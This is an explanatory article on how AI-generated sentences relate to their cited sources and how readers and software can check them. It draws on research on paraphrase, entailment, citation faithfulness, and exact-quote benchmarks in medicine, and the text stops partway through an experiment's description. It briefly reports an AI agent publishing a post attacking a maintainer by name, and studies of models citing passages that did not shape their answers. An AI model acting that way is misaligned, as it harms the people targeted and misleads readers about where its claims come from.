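# How AI-generated text relates to its source documents, and how readers can check it

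## How a generated sentence can relate to its source

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, following patterns learned from a very large body of text. It can answer a question from that training alone, but many products first fetch documents and have the model answer from those. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Researchers proposed it in 2020, and chatbots that search the web now use it, as do assistants that answer from a company's own files.

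The operator of a RAG system cuts the documents into short passages, often of a hundred words or so. A search program ranks the passages by how well they match the user's question and gives the model the best few along with the question. The model then writes its answer. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that standard RAG does not produce citations. To add them, the operator can instruct the model to put a numbered marker after each sentence as it writes. Alternatively, a separate step can search for passages that match the finished answer. These are called post-hoc citations, and the cited source may not have shaped the sentence at all. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. They found a consistent trade-off between how much of an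 answer carries citations and how often the citations are correct, and the quality of the search mattered most under both approaches.

The reader gets a sentence and a reference to a document. How much work it takes to check the sentence depends on how it relates to the document, but the reference only shows where to look.

### One source and six sentences

Take an invented clinical trial in which some patients got a drug and others a placebo, a dummy treatment. The model has this passage in front of it:

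> Of 120 patients given the drug, 40 improved; of 120 given a placebo, 20 improved. All were aged 60 to 75.

Each sentence in the table below could appear in an answer with a citation to that passage. Each makes one claim (a checkable statement) and has its own support relation (the way it depends on the source passage). Entailment is the most useful tool for telling these relations apart. Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is.

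| Support relation | Claim | Does the passage entail the claim? | Does the claim entail the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "Of 120 patients given the drug, 40 improved." | Yes | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Of the 120 who took the drug, 40 got better. | Yes | Yes |
| Compression | More patients improved on the drug than on placebo. | Yes | No |
| Deduction | Twice as many improved on the drug. | Yes | No |
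| Induction | The drug helps older people. | No | No |
| Assumption-dependent | The drug is worth prescribing. | Only with added premises | No |

(In the first two rows "the passage" means the clause about the drug group. The other rows draw on more of the text.)

A quotation repeats the source's words exactly and marks them as the source's. Changing one word inside the quotation marks makes the quotation false, even if the meaning stays the same.

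A paraphrase has the same content as its source in different words, so each text follows from the other. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) describes this as entailment in both directions, but adds that researchers usually ignore fine distinctions and accept "almost" the same information. The trial example contains one of those distinctions, because not all patients who are *given* a drug *take* it. If thirty of them never took the tablets, the source would still be true but the paraphrase would be false. A trial statistician would object to the paraphrase, though most readers would accept it. Ordinary usage is looser still. In a corpus described in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators marked only 64% of the paraphrases as entailing each other in both directions. Another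 28% had entailment in one direction only, and 8% had none. In one such pair, one text was about having a higher chance of getting something and the other was about actually getting it.

How a sentence relates to its source also depends on which passage the reader compares it with. "Of the 120 who took the drug, 40 got better" is a paraphrase of the first clause but a compression of the whole passage, because it omits the placebo group. A reader who sees only this sentence may credit the drug with all 40 recoveries, when the placebo figures suggest that about half of those patients would have improved anyway.

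Compression leaves out or merges content, so the claim contains less information than the passage. "More patients improved on the drug than on placebo" must be true if the passage is, but a reader could not recover the 40, the 20 or the ages from it. "Twice as many improved on the drug" is a deduction, which is a claim that the source does not state but that must be true if the source is. In both cases the passage entails the claim but the claim does not entail the passage, so entailment cannot be used to distinguish compression from deduction. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) puts both in a single class of "entailed" text, which may drop information and may also contract steps of reasoning. Its formal condition for a paraphrase is Q ⇔ u, where Q is the set of cited quotes and u is the generated sentence. For entailed text, the condition is only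 Q ⇒ u.

The amount of content does not distinguish them either. In this example, the deduction ("twice as many") is the stronger claim, because it entails the other ("more").

What does differ is the reasoning between passage and claim. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, draw a line in nearly the right place. Explicit entailment, in their terms, follows from the meanings of the words and the grammar, while implied entailment needs an "additional cognitive step". In one of their examples a shopper who forgot his bag grumbles and tells the cashier he needs to purchase one. That he needs to buy a bag is explicit. That the store gives out no free bags is implied. (Their implied class is a good deal wider than deduction. It takes in conversational hints, such as answering a party invitation with "I am too tired", and strictly speaking a tired person might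 still come.)

The line between compression and deduction is blurry for the simplest claims, because even seeing that 40 is more than 20 is a step, though one too small to notice. "Twice as many" takes a division, and "the improvement rate was about 17 percentage points higher" takes two divisions and a subtraction. A workable rule is to call a claim a compression if the reader can confirm it by looking, and a deduction if the reader has to work something out.

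Automatic checkers are also less reliable on implied claims. Havaldar and colleagues trained a model on each of four standard entailment datasets in turn and tested it on explicit and implied entailments. It recognised 90% to 98% of the explicit ones, but only 50% to 53% of the implied ones after training on three of the datasets and 71% after training on the fourth. The test items mostly involve social cues rather than arithmetic, so the figures don't apply directly to a sentence like "twice as many", but they are a reason not to treat a checker's "unsupported" verdict as proof that a deduction is bad.

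A source does not entail conclusions drawn from it by induction. "The drug helps older people" extends the result from the patients in the trial to a much wider group, and it can be false even if every number in the source is right. If the drug did nothing and patients were assigned to the two groups at random, a gap as large as 40 against 20 would occur by chance about three times in a thousand, so chance is a poor explanation. But the passage has no information about random assignment or how these 240 people came to be in the trial, and none of them was over 75.

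Entailment also fails in both directions for "The drug cures baldness", which is invented. The trial gives a real reason to believe the generalisation "The drug helps older people", but none to believe that the drug cures baldness. Comparing the wording won't show how strong that reason is. Entailment also has a strict and a loose definition. Work on language processing commonly uses the loose one, which Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis adopt: a person who reads and trusts the first text would infer that the second is *most likely* true. By that standard, "The drug helps older people" could well pass as entailed. It fails the strict definition, which requires the second text to be true whenever the first is.

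The last example, "The drug is worth prescribing", is an assumption-dependent claim, which follows only if someone adds premises that the source doesn't contain. The side effects must be tolerable, the price must be acceptable, there must be no better drug, and whatever the trial counted as "improved" must be something patients care about. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis write this pattern as (T ∧ B) ⊨ H, meaning that the text T and background knowledge B together entail the claim H. In their example, "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci", provided B includes the rule that what someone paints is that person's work. That rule is uncontroversial, but many doctors could dispute the premises about the drug.

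This category could absorb the others. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) concede in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that almost any inference can be described as needing a tacit premise. In their toy example, getting from "The cat sat on the mat" to "an animal sat on the mat" takes the premise that cats are animals. The induction about older people also becomes a deduction once somebody adds "what happened to these patients happens to older people generally". The category needs a limit, and a sensible one is to ignore premises that every competent reader grants and apply the label only to claims whose missing premise a reasonable person might reject. Induction still deserves a separate name, because its missing premise always has the same shape (the cases studied resemble the rest), so the reader knows what to look for.

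### What a yes-or-no verdict leaves out

Most evaluation of AI answers ignores these differences and checks only whether the source supports the claim, which is called binary groundedness. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gave an early and careful statement of this approach. It counts a statement s as attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". Annotators first read the statement without the source and judged whether it was understandable. They then read the source and judged whether it supported *all* of the information in the statement. Five people judged each item, and they were told to mark a statement "not fully attributable" if it had misleading wording, missing context or even a slightly altered detail.

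In the trial example, "According to the report, 40 of the 120 who took the drug got better" and "According to the report, twice as many improved on the drug" both sound fine. A careful annotator should hesitate over "According to the report, the drug helps older people," though a hurried one might accept it. "According to the report, the drug is worth prescribing" is wrong because the report contains no such recommendation.

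So the test is useful at the lower end of the table. People without training in linguistics can also learn to apply it, a practical merit that richer schemes have to match. But it gives the same "yes" to four different relations, and the same "no" to a fair generalisation and a fabrication. Rashkin and colleagues' main example shows how much reasoning a "yes" can require. The source gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month an album came out, November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test, and so would a word-for-word copy of either date. Someone checking the copy only has to find it in the source, while someone checking the age has to notice that his birthday fell before November and then subtract. In a harder case from the paper, a system adds up the running times of three *Lord of the Rings* films (178, 179 and 201 minutes)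 and gives 558 minutes for the trilogy. The sum is right, but the claim also depends on knowing that these three films make up the trilogy and assuming that all three times are for the theatrical editions. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that some uses would need finer measures than yes or no.

Sarkar and colleagues found the same spread when they gave four commercial systems a short report on an invented company and asked for its revenue in the second quarter of 2025. One system returned only the figure, $847.2 million. Another quoted the figure with the words around it, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth gave $847.2 million as "revenue" where the report had "total revenue", which relies on the unstated assumption that the person asking meant total revenue. A check that labels sentences only as supported or unsupported would pass all four. The researchers worry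 that a reader who sees the label "supported" won't ask how the source supports the claim. Several groups have since tried to label each sentence with its relation to the source.

### Support, truth and origin

A sentence can be fully supported by its source and correctly cited, yet still be false because the source is wrong. Suppose a clerk at the trial typed 40 where the true count was 30. "Twice as many improved on the drug" would then be supported but false, while "More patients improved on the drug than on placebo" would still be true, though only by luck. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality out of their test, to be assessed separately.

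Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish a source that corroborates a claim from one that contributed to it. Corroboration is a relation between two texts, regardless of who or what wrote the claim. Contribution is causal, meaning that the output would have been different without the source. They defined contribution for training documents, and *ContextCite* (2024) extends it to the documents in a model's prompt. The corroborating and contributing sources can differ. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no passage corroborates the result, but a method that traces contribution can still find the sentence the model misread.

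In the trial example, the model's training data might have included press coverage of the same study. The model could have written "40 got better" from that coverage, then cited the passage because the number matched. The sentence would look the same as one based on the passage. The difference would show only if someone changed the document. If the passage said 38 instead of 40, a model using it would write 38, while one relying on its training would still write 40.

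Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation, and they tested for it in Command R+, a model built for cited answers. They took short phrases from the model's own answers, added them to other passages and asked the questions again. The model then cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model and included a control run without the added words. Their rates for relevant but uncited passages were 9% to 15% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 3% on one based on web pages. They also showed that a 55% rate from another of the original conditions was weak evidence on its own, because the words had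 been added to passages the model was already citing for something else. In one case, their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead.

A model that did use the Ledger article might still cite a second passage because it contains the model's own words, so the test is stronger evidence that citations follow surface wording than it is of where answers come from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) found similar evidence inside one model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The mechanism that determines whether that model cites relied heavily on matching names between the document and the question.

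Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where claims came from, using the kind of edit described above. They replaced a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and counted how often the model repeated the old one. Six open models did so for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be tested, and in the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those remembered claims still carried a citation. The rates depend on the size of the change. For one model, the rate rose from 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off. All six models were small, with no more than 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

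Abbas and colleagues also report that an automatic support checker did no better than chance at spotting claims the model had made from memory. They attribute this to the model picking citations that agree with what it remembers. That explanation is surely right for ordinary use, where memory and passage match, but it fits their own experiment less well. The edit had removed the remembered value from every passage, so the cited text contradicted the claim, and a person comparing the two dates would have caught it. The checker seems to have failed that test because it was bad at comparing numbers.

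The origin of a claim matters mainly to readers who don't open the source and who take the citation as a sign that the model worked from the document. Readers who do open it can check whether the passage entails the claim, which doesn't depend on who or what wrote the claim first.

### The steps of a check

A reader who checks a generated sentence against its source may need to find the passage, compare the words, read the context and test the reasoning. How the source supports the sentence determines which of these steps are quick.

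How easily a reader can find the source passage depends first on how precise the citation is. In Schreieder and colleagues' survey, 43% of the studies cited whole documents, 40% cited paragraphs, and only 12% cited individual sentences. An imprecise citation hardly matters for a quotation, because the reader can search for the quoted words. But a search for a paraphrase such as "got better" won't find a passage that says "improved", and a compression may draw on several passages. In both cases, the reader has to read the source until they have found everything the sentence is based on.

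Checking the wording of a quotation is mechanical, because the words either match the source or don't. For a paraphrase, comparing the words is the main task, and a reader looks for differences such as "given" versus "took". *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, by Worledge and colleagues, explains that someone checking a quotation only has to make sure it hasn't been taken out of context, while someone checking a paraphrase must also decide whether the new words are faithful to the source. Worledge and colleagues also timed readers doing this.

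An accurate quotation can still mislead when it is taken out of context. "Of 120 patients given the drug, 40 improved" is exact, but without the next clause in the source, it makes the drug look about twice as good as the trial suggests. Compressions need the same care, because readers can only find what was dropped, and judge whether it matters, by going back to the source.

The first three relations involve hardly any reasoning to test. Readers can test a deduction by repeating the step, which has a right answer. For an induction, they can check who took part, how many there were and whether the claim extends beyond them, but how far to trust the generalization is a matter of judgment. To test "The drug is worth prescribing", readers first have to work out the missing premises, then look in other documents for side effects, prices and rival drugs, because the cited document doesn't mention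 them.

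## False quotations in print and medical answers built on exact quotes

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an account that he took to be an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks online with little supervision). The account then published a blog post attacking him by name, and he described the affair on his blog. Ars Technica printed several sentences as quotations from his blog, but he had never written them.

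404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* includes one of the false quotations attributed to Shambaugh, a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* includes another, about agents that "generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". His real post was much blunter. According to the copy in the AI Incident Database, he wrote that "an AI attempted to bully its way into your software by attacking my reputation".

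Benj Edwards, who wrote the article with Kyle Orland, explained what had happened in a statement that appears in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He was working from bed with a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's new post to a draft from the day before. He tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract exact passages and list them for his outline. The tool refused to process the post, which described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. Somewhere in that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which went into his notes as quotations. He then used the notes without checking them against the blog. Orland trusted him to have copied the quotes correctly.

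Edwards doesn't say whether he or ChatGPT put the quotation marks around the paraphrase. If his account is right, ChatGPT had the full text of the post, and that didn't prevent the false quotes. Shambaugh had first guessed instead that a chatbot made up the quotes because his blog blocks AI programs from reading it.

Ars Technica took the article down. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, wrote that "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said", and the site later fired Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. As Aftermath points out, the blog post was only a couple of pages long, and searching it for a few words of each quotation would have taken seconds.

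Two months later the New York Times made a similar mistake. On 14 April it quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" in a March speech. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* dates the correction to 1 May, when the paper substituted real quotations from an April speech. Willison (2026) reproduces the editors' note, which describes the remark as a summary of Poilievre's views "that A.I. rendered as a quotation". A reader seems to have spotted the problem first. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* traces the complaint to a reply on the social network Bluesky the day after publication.

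In May, faulty quotations came to light in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 faulty quotations in the book. The manuscript had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum says AI tools "fixed" some of the quotes while he was editing with them. If so, a quotation could have been right in an early draft and wrong in the printed book, and only a check of the final text would have caught the error.

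Some of the bad quotations were at least partly real. The New York Times, which uncovered them, found that one from the philosopher Lee McIntyre contained several made-up words, though he said it did not misrepresent his views. Another used the journalist Meredith Broussard's real words but credited them to her book, when she had said them in an interview.

### What quotation marks promise

Quotation marks present words as the source's own, so readers can use a quotation as evidence of more than its general meaning. If Poilievre had called his opponents turncoats, that would show something about his tone and how far he was prepared to go. When a reporter writes that he criticised politicians for changing sides, readers know the reporter chose the words. The AI summary may have described his views fairly (the editors' note doesn't settle this), but putting it in quotation marks made it a false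 report of an insult.

This makes quotation stricter than the other ways a sentence can depend on its source. The McIntyre quote would probably pass the "According to ..." test of Rashkin and colleagues, but it is still a false quotation.

Quotation marks also discourage checking. Orland, writing about Rosenbaum's book for Ars Technica, noted that fact-checkers usually assume writers have copied direct quotes word for word. That assumption was sensible when a false quotation was usually a deliberate fraud or a copying mistake, but it works badly with tools that can put a fluent paraphrase in quotation marks. Lawyers have included such quotations in court filings too. However, quotations are easier for a computer to check than any other kind of support.

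### Checking and guaranteeing the words

The simplest test is to search the source for the quotation as an unbroken run of characters (a substring). Two copies of a text often differ in trivial ways, such as a line break in the middle of a sentence, so the software first normalises both, or puts them into a common form. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a typical set of rules in *Verifiable by Construction*. Their program changes capitals to lower case, replaces curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, and reduces any run of spaces or line breaks to a single space. It also removes footnote markers, bullets and table formatting.

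They also accept quotations with an ellipsis in the middle if the pieces on either side appear in the source in the same order. The program ignores pieces shorter than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones.

Here is how those rules work on the invented trial report from the previous section, which reads: "Of 120 patients given the drug, 40 improved; of 120 given a placebo, 20 improved. All were aged 60 to 75."

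| Quotation in the answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "of 120 patients given the drug, 40 improved" | Match | The small "o" makes no difference after normalising |
| "Of 120 patients who took the drug, 40 improved" | No match | "who took" is not in the source |
| "Of 120 patients given the drug, 20 improved" | No match | The source has "40" at that point |
| "Of 120 patients given the drug ... 20 improved" | Match | Both pieces are in the source, in that order |

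The last quotation is badly wrong because it attributes the placebo group's result to the drug group. Anyone who allows ellipses has to accept this risk or have a person check each one. Normalising can also go too far, since a program that deleted punctuation instead of standardising it would match "15 mg" to "1.5 mg".

In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) gave six models 67 questions based on real queries to a veterinary assistant, and up to ten research articles for each question. The models had to support every claim with excerpts from the articles and give the line numbers. The researchers searched for each excerpt, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the six models, sort the ones the search didn't find. Its labels agreed with the researchers' own in 89% of a sample of 100.

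| Model | Exact match on the cited lines | Match anywhere in the source, ellipses allowed | Only formatting differs | Faithful paraphrase | Wholly or partly fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 96.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 84.4% | 90.0% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 95.2% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
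| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 89.4% | 1.6% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 59.5% | 2.7% | 23.3% | 14.5% |

(The last four columns add up to 100%.)

A low exact-match rate can therefore look worse than it is. GPT-5.4 lost about 14 points because it used ellipses. Outright fabrication was rare for every model except Mistral Small 4. The paraphrases are more concerning because each one repeats Edwards's mistake on a small scale. Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 30 excerpts per answer, so even a 3% rate meant that each answer contained, on average, about one paraphrase or fabrication. Software can find nearly all of these before a reader sees the answer, with very little computation.

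An operator can also have software do the copying. The software numbers the sentences in the source, the model outputs only a number, and the software looks up that sentence and prints it. Kartáč and colleagues describe a system called LongCite that uses such pointers. The printed words are then always the source's words, but the model can still point to the wrong sentence. In the trial report, it might support "The drug works" with a pointer to the second sentence, and the reader would see a genuine quotation about the patients' ages. Copying whole sentences also helps preserve context, since a pointer to the first sentence would bring in the placebo result, which a model choosing its own words could have cut.

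Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tried two other methods, together called FullCite, in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*. In the first, while the model is writing a quotation, the program blocks any next piece of text that would depart from the source document. In the second, the model writes freely, and the program then finds the passage in the cited document most similar to the quotation and substitutes it if the two are close enough.

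To measure closeness, the program divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the total number of distinct words in both, and it requires a result of at least about 0.7. "Of 120 patients on the drug, 40 improved" shares seven of nine words with the first clause of the trial report, which gives 0.78, so the program would correct "on" to "given". But "Of 120 patients given the drug, 20 improved" also scores 0.78. The program would print the correct 40 in the quotation, while the model's own sentence next to it might still use the wrong 20. A reader could catch this error by comparing the two, but not by checking only that the quotation is genuine.

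Both methods guarantee the wording of quotes, but neither made the models good at choosing relevant passages. The researchers tested two small models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, and scored them out of 100 for citing the right documents and for quoting the right passages within them. One test set, BioASQ, consists of medical questions for which people had already marked the passages that hold the answer. On this set, the smaller model scored 58 for documents and only 6 for passages when simply asked for exact quotes. Restricting its output raised the passage score to 17, and repairing the quotes raised it to 24. The larger model's passage score was 29 when simply asked and 21 with either method. These scores are somewhat harsh, because an unmarked passage might support the claim just as well.

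### Exact quotes that support only part of a claim

In most cited answers, the quotation is meant to support a sentence that the model wrote. Zhang and colleagues studied such answers in medicine, where a doctor or nurse might want to verify an answer without opening the guideline behind it. They had a language model write 222 questions from four American guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and preventing heart disease. The questions cover facts, patient cases and how to discuss a choice with a patient. One of the fourteen models tested, DeepSeek V4 Flash, selected the relevant sections once for each question, so that all fourteen would work from the same text.

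Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and put a short exact quote after every claim. Another program picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim and checked whether each had a quote that matched the cited section, using the rules described above. Then DeepSeek V4 Flash, which also served as the judge, read only the question, the claim and the matching quotes. It decided whether the quotes supported all, some or none of the points in the claim, or contradicted it.

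The strict support rate is the share of claims for which the quotes supported every point. The lenient rate also includes claims for which the quotes supported only some points. Both rates leave out claims with no matching quote. The table gives results for eight of the models and breaks down the strict rate by claim length.

| Model | Claims with a matching quote | Strict support | Lenient support | Strict, under 25 words | Strict, 25–34 words | Strict, 35 words or more |
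|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 79.0% | 99.8% | 80.9% | 75.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 76.9% | 100.0% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 73.8% | 99.8% | 81.6% | 70.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 99.8% | 77.5% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 44.1% | 83.1% | 47.1% | 44.4% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.8% | 99.7% | 59.3% | 42.6% | 28.1% |
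| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 36.2% | 87.4% | 44.2% | 42.3% | 26.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 99.4% | 48.9% | 35.5% | 24.7% |

The larger models had little trouble copying quotes exactly. Eleven of the fourteen models had a matching quote for more than 90% of their claims. The other three, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and GLM-4.7 Flash, are all small models, and they did worse partly because of how they laid out their answers. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its quotes at the end of the answer, where the program credited them only to the last claim. When the researchers let a citation count for up to five claims before it, the share of that model's claims with a citation rose from 50% to 86%. A reader could also match the quotes to the claims in such an answer, but that takes extra work.

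Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims, and 645 of them had at least one matching quote, but the judge found full support for only 244 of those 645. It found partial support for 399 and no support for 2. The strict rate, which counts only full support, was therefore 37.8%, while the lenient rate, which also counts partial support, was 99.7%. The lenient rate shows little more than that the quotes were on the right subject, because a claim counts if even one of its points is supported.

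In one example, Opus advised telling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). The quote gives the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. Of the 401 Opus claims without full support, the judge attributed 347 to an added detail like this that the quotes did not cover. Another 40 claims were stronger than the quote, for instance using "must" in place of "should".

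Longer claims hold more details, so a short quote is more likely to miss one. For twelve of the fourteen models, strict support fell at each step from short claims to long ones. More than half of Opus's claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% for GPT-5.4, but length accounts for only a small part of the difference between the two models' strict rates. If Opus had matched GPT-5.4's mix of claim lengths but kept its own success rate at each length, its strict rate would have been about 45%, still far below GPT-5.4's 76.9%. Relative to the length of its claims, Opus quoted about as much text as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did almost twice as well, so Opus was not quoting unusually little.

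The instructions also played a part, because they asked for a "SHORT" passage, and a model that follows this closely will leave things out. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supports "EVERY" point of the claim, the share of all Opus claims fully supported by matching quotes rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. (The 37.1% is lower than the 37.8% above because it also counts claims without a matching quote.) Some of that gain is probably chance. Two repeat runs with the original wording gave 43.4% and 43.2%, so the true improvement is more likely around 13 points than 17. Quotes became about a quarter longer across all the models, which gives the reader only a little more to read.

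Most of the missing details were somewhere in the guidelines. The researchers gave the judge model 345 of the partly supported Opus claims and had it search the sections Opus had read. For 316 of them, it found a passage that matched the guideline word for word and that it judged to supply the missing detail. Counting those claims as supported would raise the total to 85.1% of all Opus claims. That figure is probably a little high, because software checked the wording of the new passages but nobody separately judged whether they supplied the missing details. The result still suggests that Opus mostly quoted too little rather than making things up. But a doctor can't tell whether a detail was left out of the quote or made up without opening the guideline, which the exact quotes were supposed to make unnecessary.

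These results depend on the judge model. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on 91% and 89% of them. Both accepted all 30 cases in the sample that it had rated fully supported. They thought it was too strict on four or five of the 30 it had rated partly supported, so by their standard the strict rates are, if anything, too low. A different judge model, Grok 4.3, was harsher and gave Opus only 29.6%, but it ranked the same four models at the top and Kimi K3 at the bottom.

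When an exact quote appears next to a claim, the reader doesn't have to search for the passage but still has to check each detail of the claim against the quote. In a long sentence, it makes sense to start with the details that would do the most harm if they were wrong. The next section covers how long people take to do such checks.

Kartáč and colleagues built a scoring method on that idea. A language model splits each passage of an answer into single claims and rates the harm each could do if it were wrong, from 1 for the meaning of an abbreviation to 5 for a drug dose. The method raises each rating to the power 2.426, so the dose has a weight of about 50 and the abbreviation a weight of 1. The score is the supported claims' share of the total weight. If an answer contains only those two claims and the excerpts support only the abbreviation, a simple count gives 50%, but the weighted score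 is about 2%. With the best judge model, verdicts on whether claims were supported agreed well with those of veterinary experts, with a correlation of 0.80. The experts agreed less among themselves about harm, so the exact weights are less reliable than the general principle that more harmful errors should count for more.

### Exact words in the wrong setting

A match shows that the quoted words are in the document, but it doesn't show the words around them. For example, the quote "the drug slows memory loss" would match a report that says "There is no evidence that the drug slows memory loss". The aspirin quote has a milder form of this problem. It begins mid-sentence, with "should be counseled", so a reader can't see which patients the sentence is about.

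People also produce misleading quotes without AI. In September 2024 the Canadian broadcaster CTV joined several clips of Poilievre speaking into one misleading quote, according to GZERO Media's *Conservative leader fights with broadcaster*. The network apologised, but his party stopped giving it interviews. Unlike the "turncoats" remark, the quote was made of words he had said. A substring search that allowed for ellipses could pass a written version of such a quote if the pieces were in their original order.

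Even a quotation with its context intact may be a poor choice if other passages support the opposite conclusion. This can happen without any intent to mislead. In the FullCite tests on BioASQ, each question came with five relevant documents, yet 81.8% of the citations went to the first two. A reader who checked every quotation in those answers would learn little about the other three documents without reading them.

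The source may also have misquoted someone. While the Ars Technica article was online, a chatbot could have copied one of its false quotations exactly, attributed it to Shambaugh and cited the article. A substring search would have found the quotation in the article. To discover the error, a reader would have had to search Shambaugh's own blog rather than just the cited article.

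## An experiment on rewording and the time readers need to check it

In 2024, Worledge and colleagues at Stanford University gave people the same information in several forms and timed them as they checked it, to find out how rewording affects the time readers need. They had first surveyed 200 people, who preferred search engines to chatbots for high-stakes questions because they wanted to know where the information came from, but liked chatbots for convenience and for answers that fitted their needs. A search engine shows pieces of web pages as they are, while a chatbot rewrites them, and the researchers wanted to study forms of text between these two.

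### Five kinds of answer from the same quotes

They defined five kinds of answer. In the table, u is a sentence (in an extractive answer, it can be a longer passage), Q again stands for the quotes cited for u, and q is a single quote.

| Kind of answer | Formal condition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | u = q | A list of passages copied from the sources |
| Quoted | Q ⇔ u, and each q appears in quotation marks inside u | Exact quotes, joined by as few other words as possible |
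| Paraphrased | Q ⇔ u | The same information in other words |
| Entailed | Q ⇒ u | May drop information or draw conclusions, but adds nothing |
| Abstractive | Q ⇒ the cited claims in u | May also add claims that have no source |

The conditions describe what each kind of answer is meant to do, and nothing in the method forced the model to meet them.

For half of the question sets, the researchers searched Google, cut the top 50 results into snippets of about 1,000 characters and kept the ten most relevant. The other half came with suitable passages. GPT-4 then wrote ten quoted answers to each question from the snippets, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest words outside quotation marks. On average, 82% of the words in the kept answers were inside quotation marks. The extractive answer consisted of the snippets that those quotes came from.

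GPT-4 produced the other three kinds by rewriting the quoted answer, without seeing the snippets again. The instructions were to rephrase each sentence (paraphrased), to cut details and replace premises with their conclusions (entailed), or to do all that and add outside information (abstractive). Finally, it matched each new sentence to the quotes that supported it, using only quotes from the quoted answer. Because all five kinds drew on the same quotes, differences in checking time should come mainly from the rewriting.

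The researchers also tested two systems that worked differently. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory, and Google's Vertex software then looked for web passages to cite. The other was Google's Gemini chatbot with its "double-check response" feature, as it worked in August and September 2024.

### The test and its measures

The seven systems answered 480 questions of four kinds: real Google searches, Google searches with "Explain to a third-grader" added in front, questions that needed facts from several sources, and medical questions from the public. Thirty-one workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged the answers after passing a test and getting personal feedback. No worker checked citations for the same question in two forms, because already knowing the sources would have made them faster the second time. Only 14 of the 31 workers checked the citations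 from Vertex and Gemini, which came in a later batch.

The workers rated each whole answer from 1 to 3 for fluency and for perceived usefulness. The other three measures were about citations, and two of them, citation precision and citation coverage, come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports at least one claim in the sentence they accompany. Citation coverage, which the paper calls recall, is the share of sentences whose claims are all supported by their citations.

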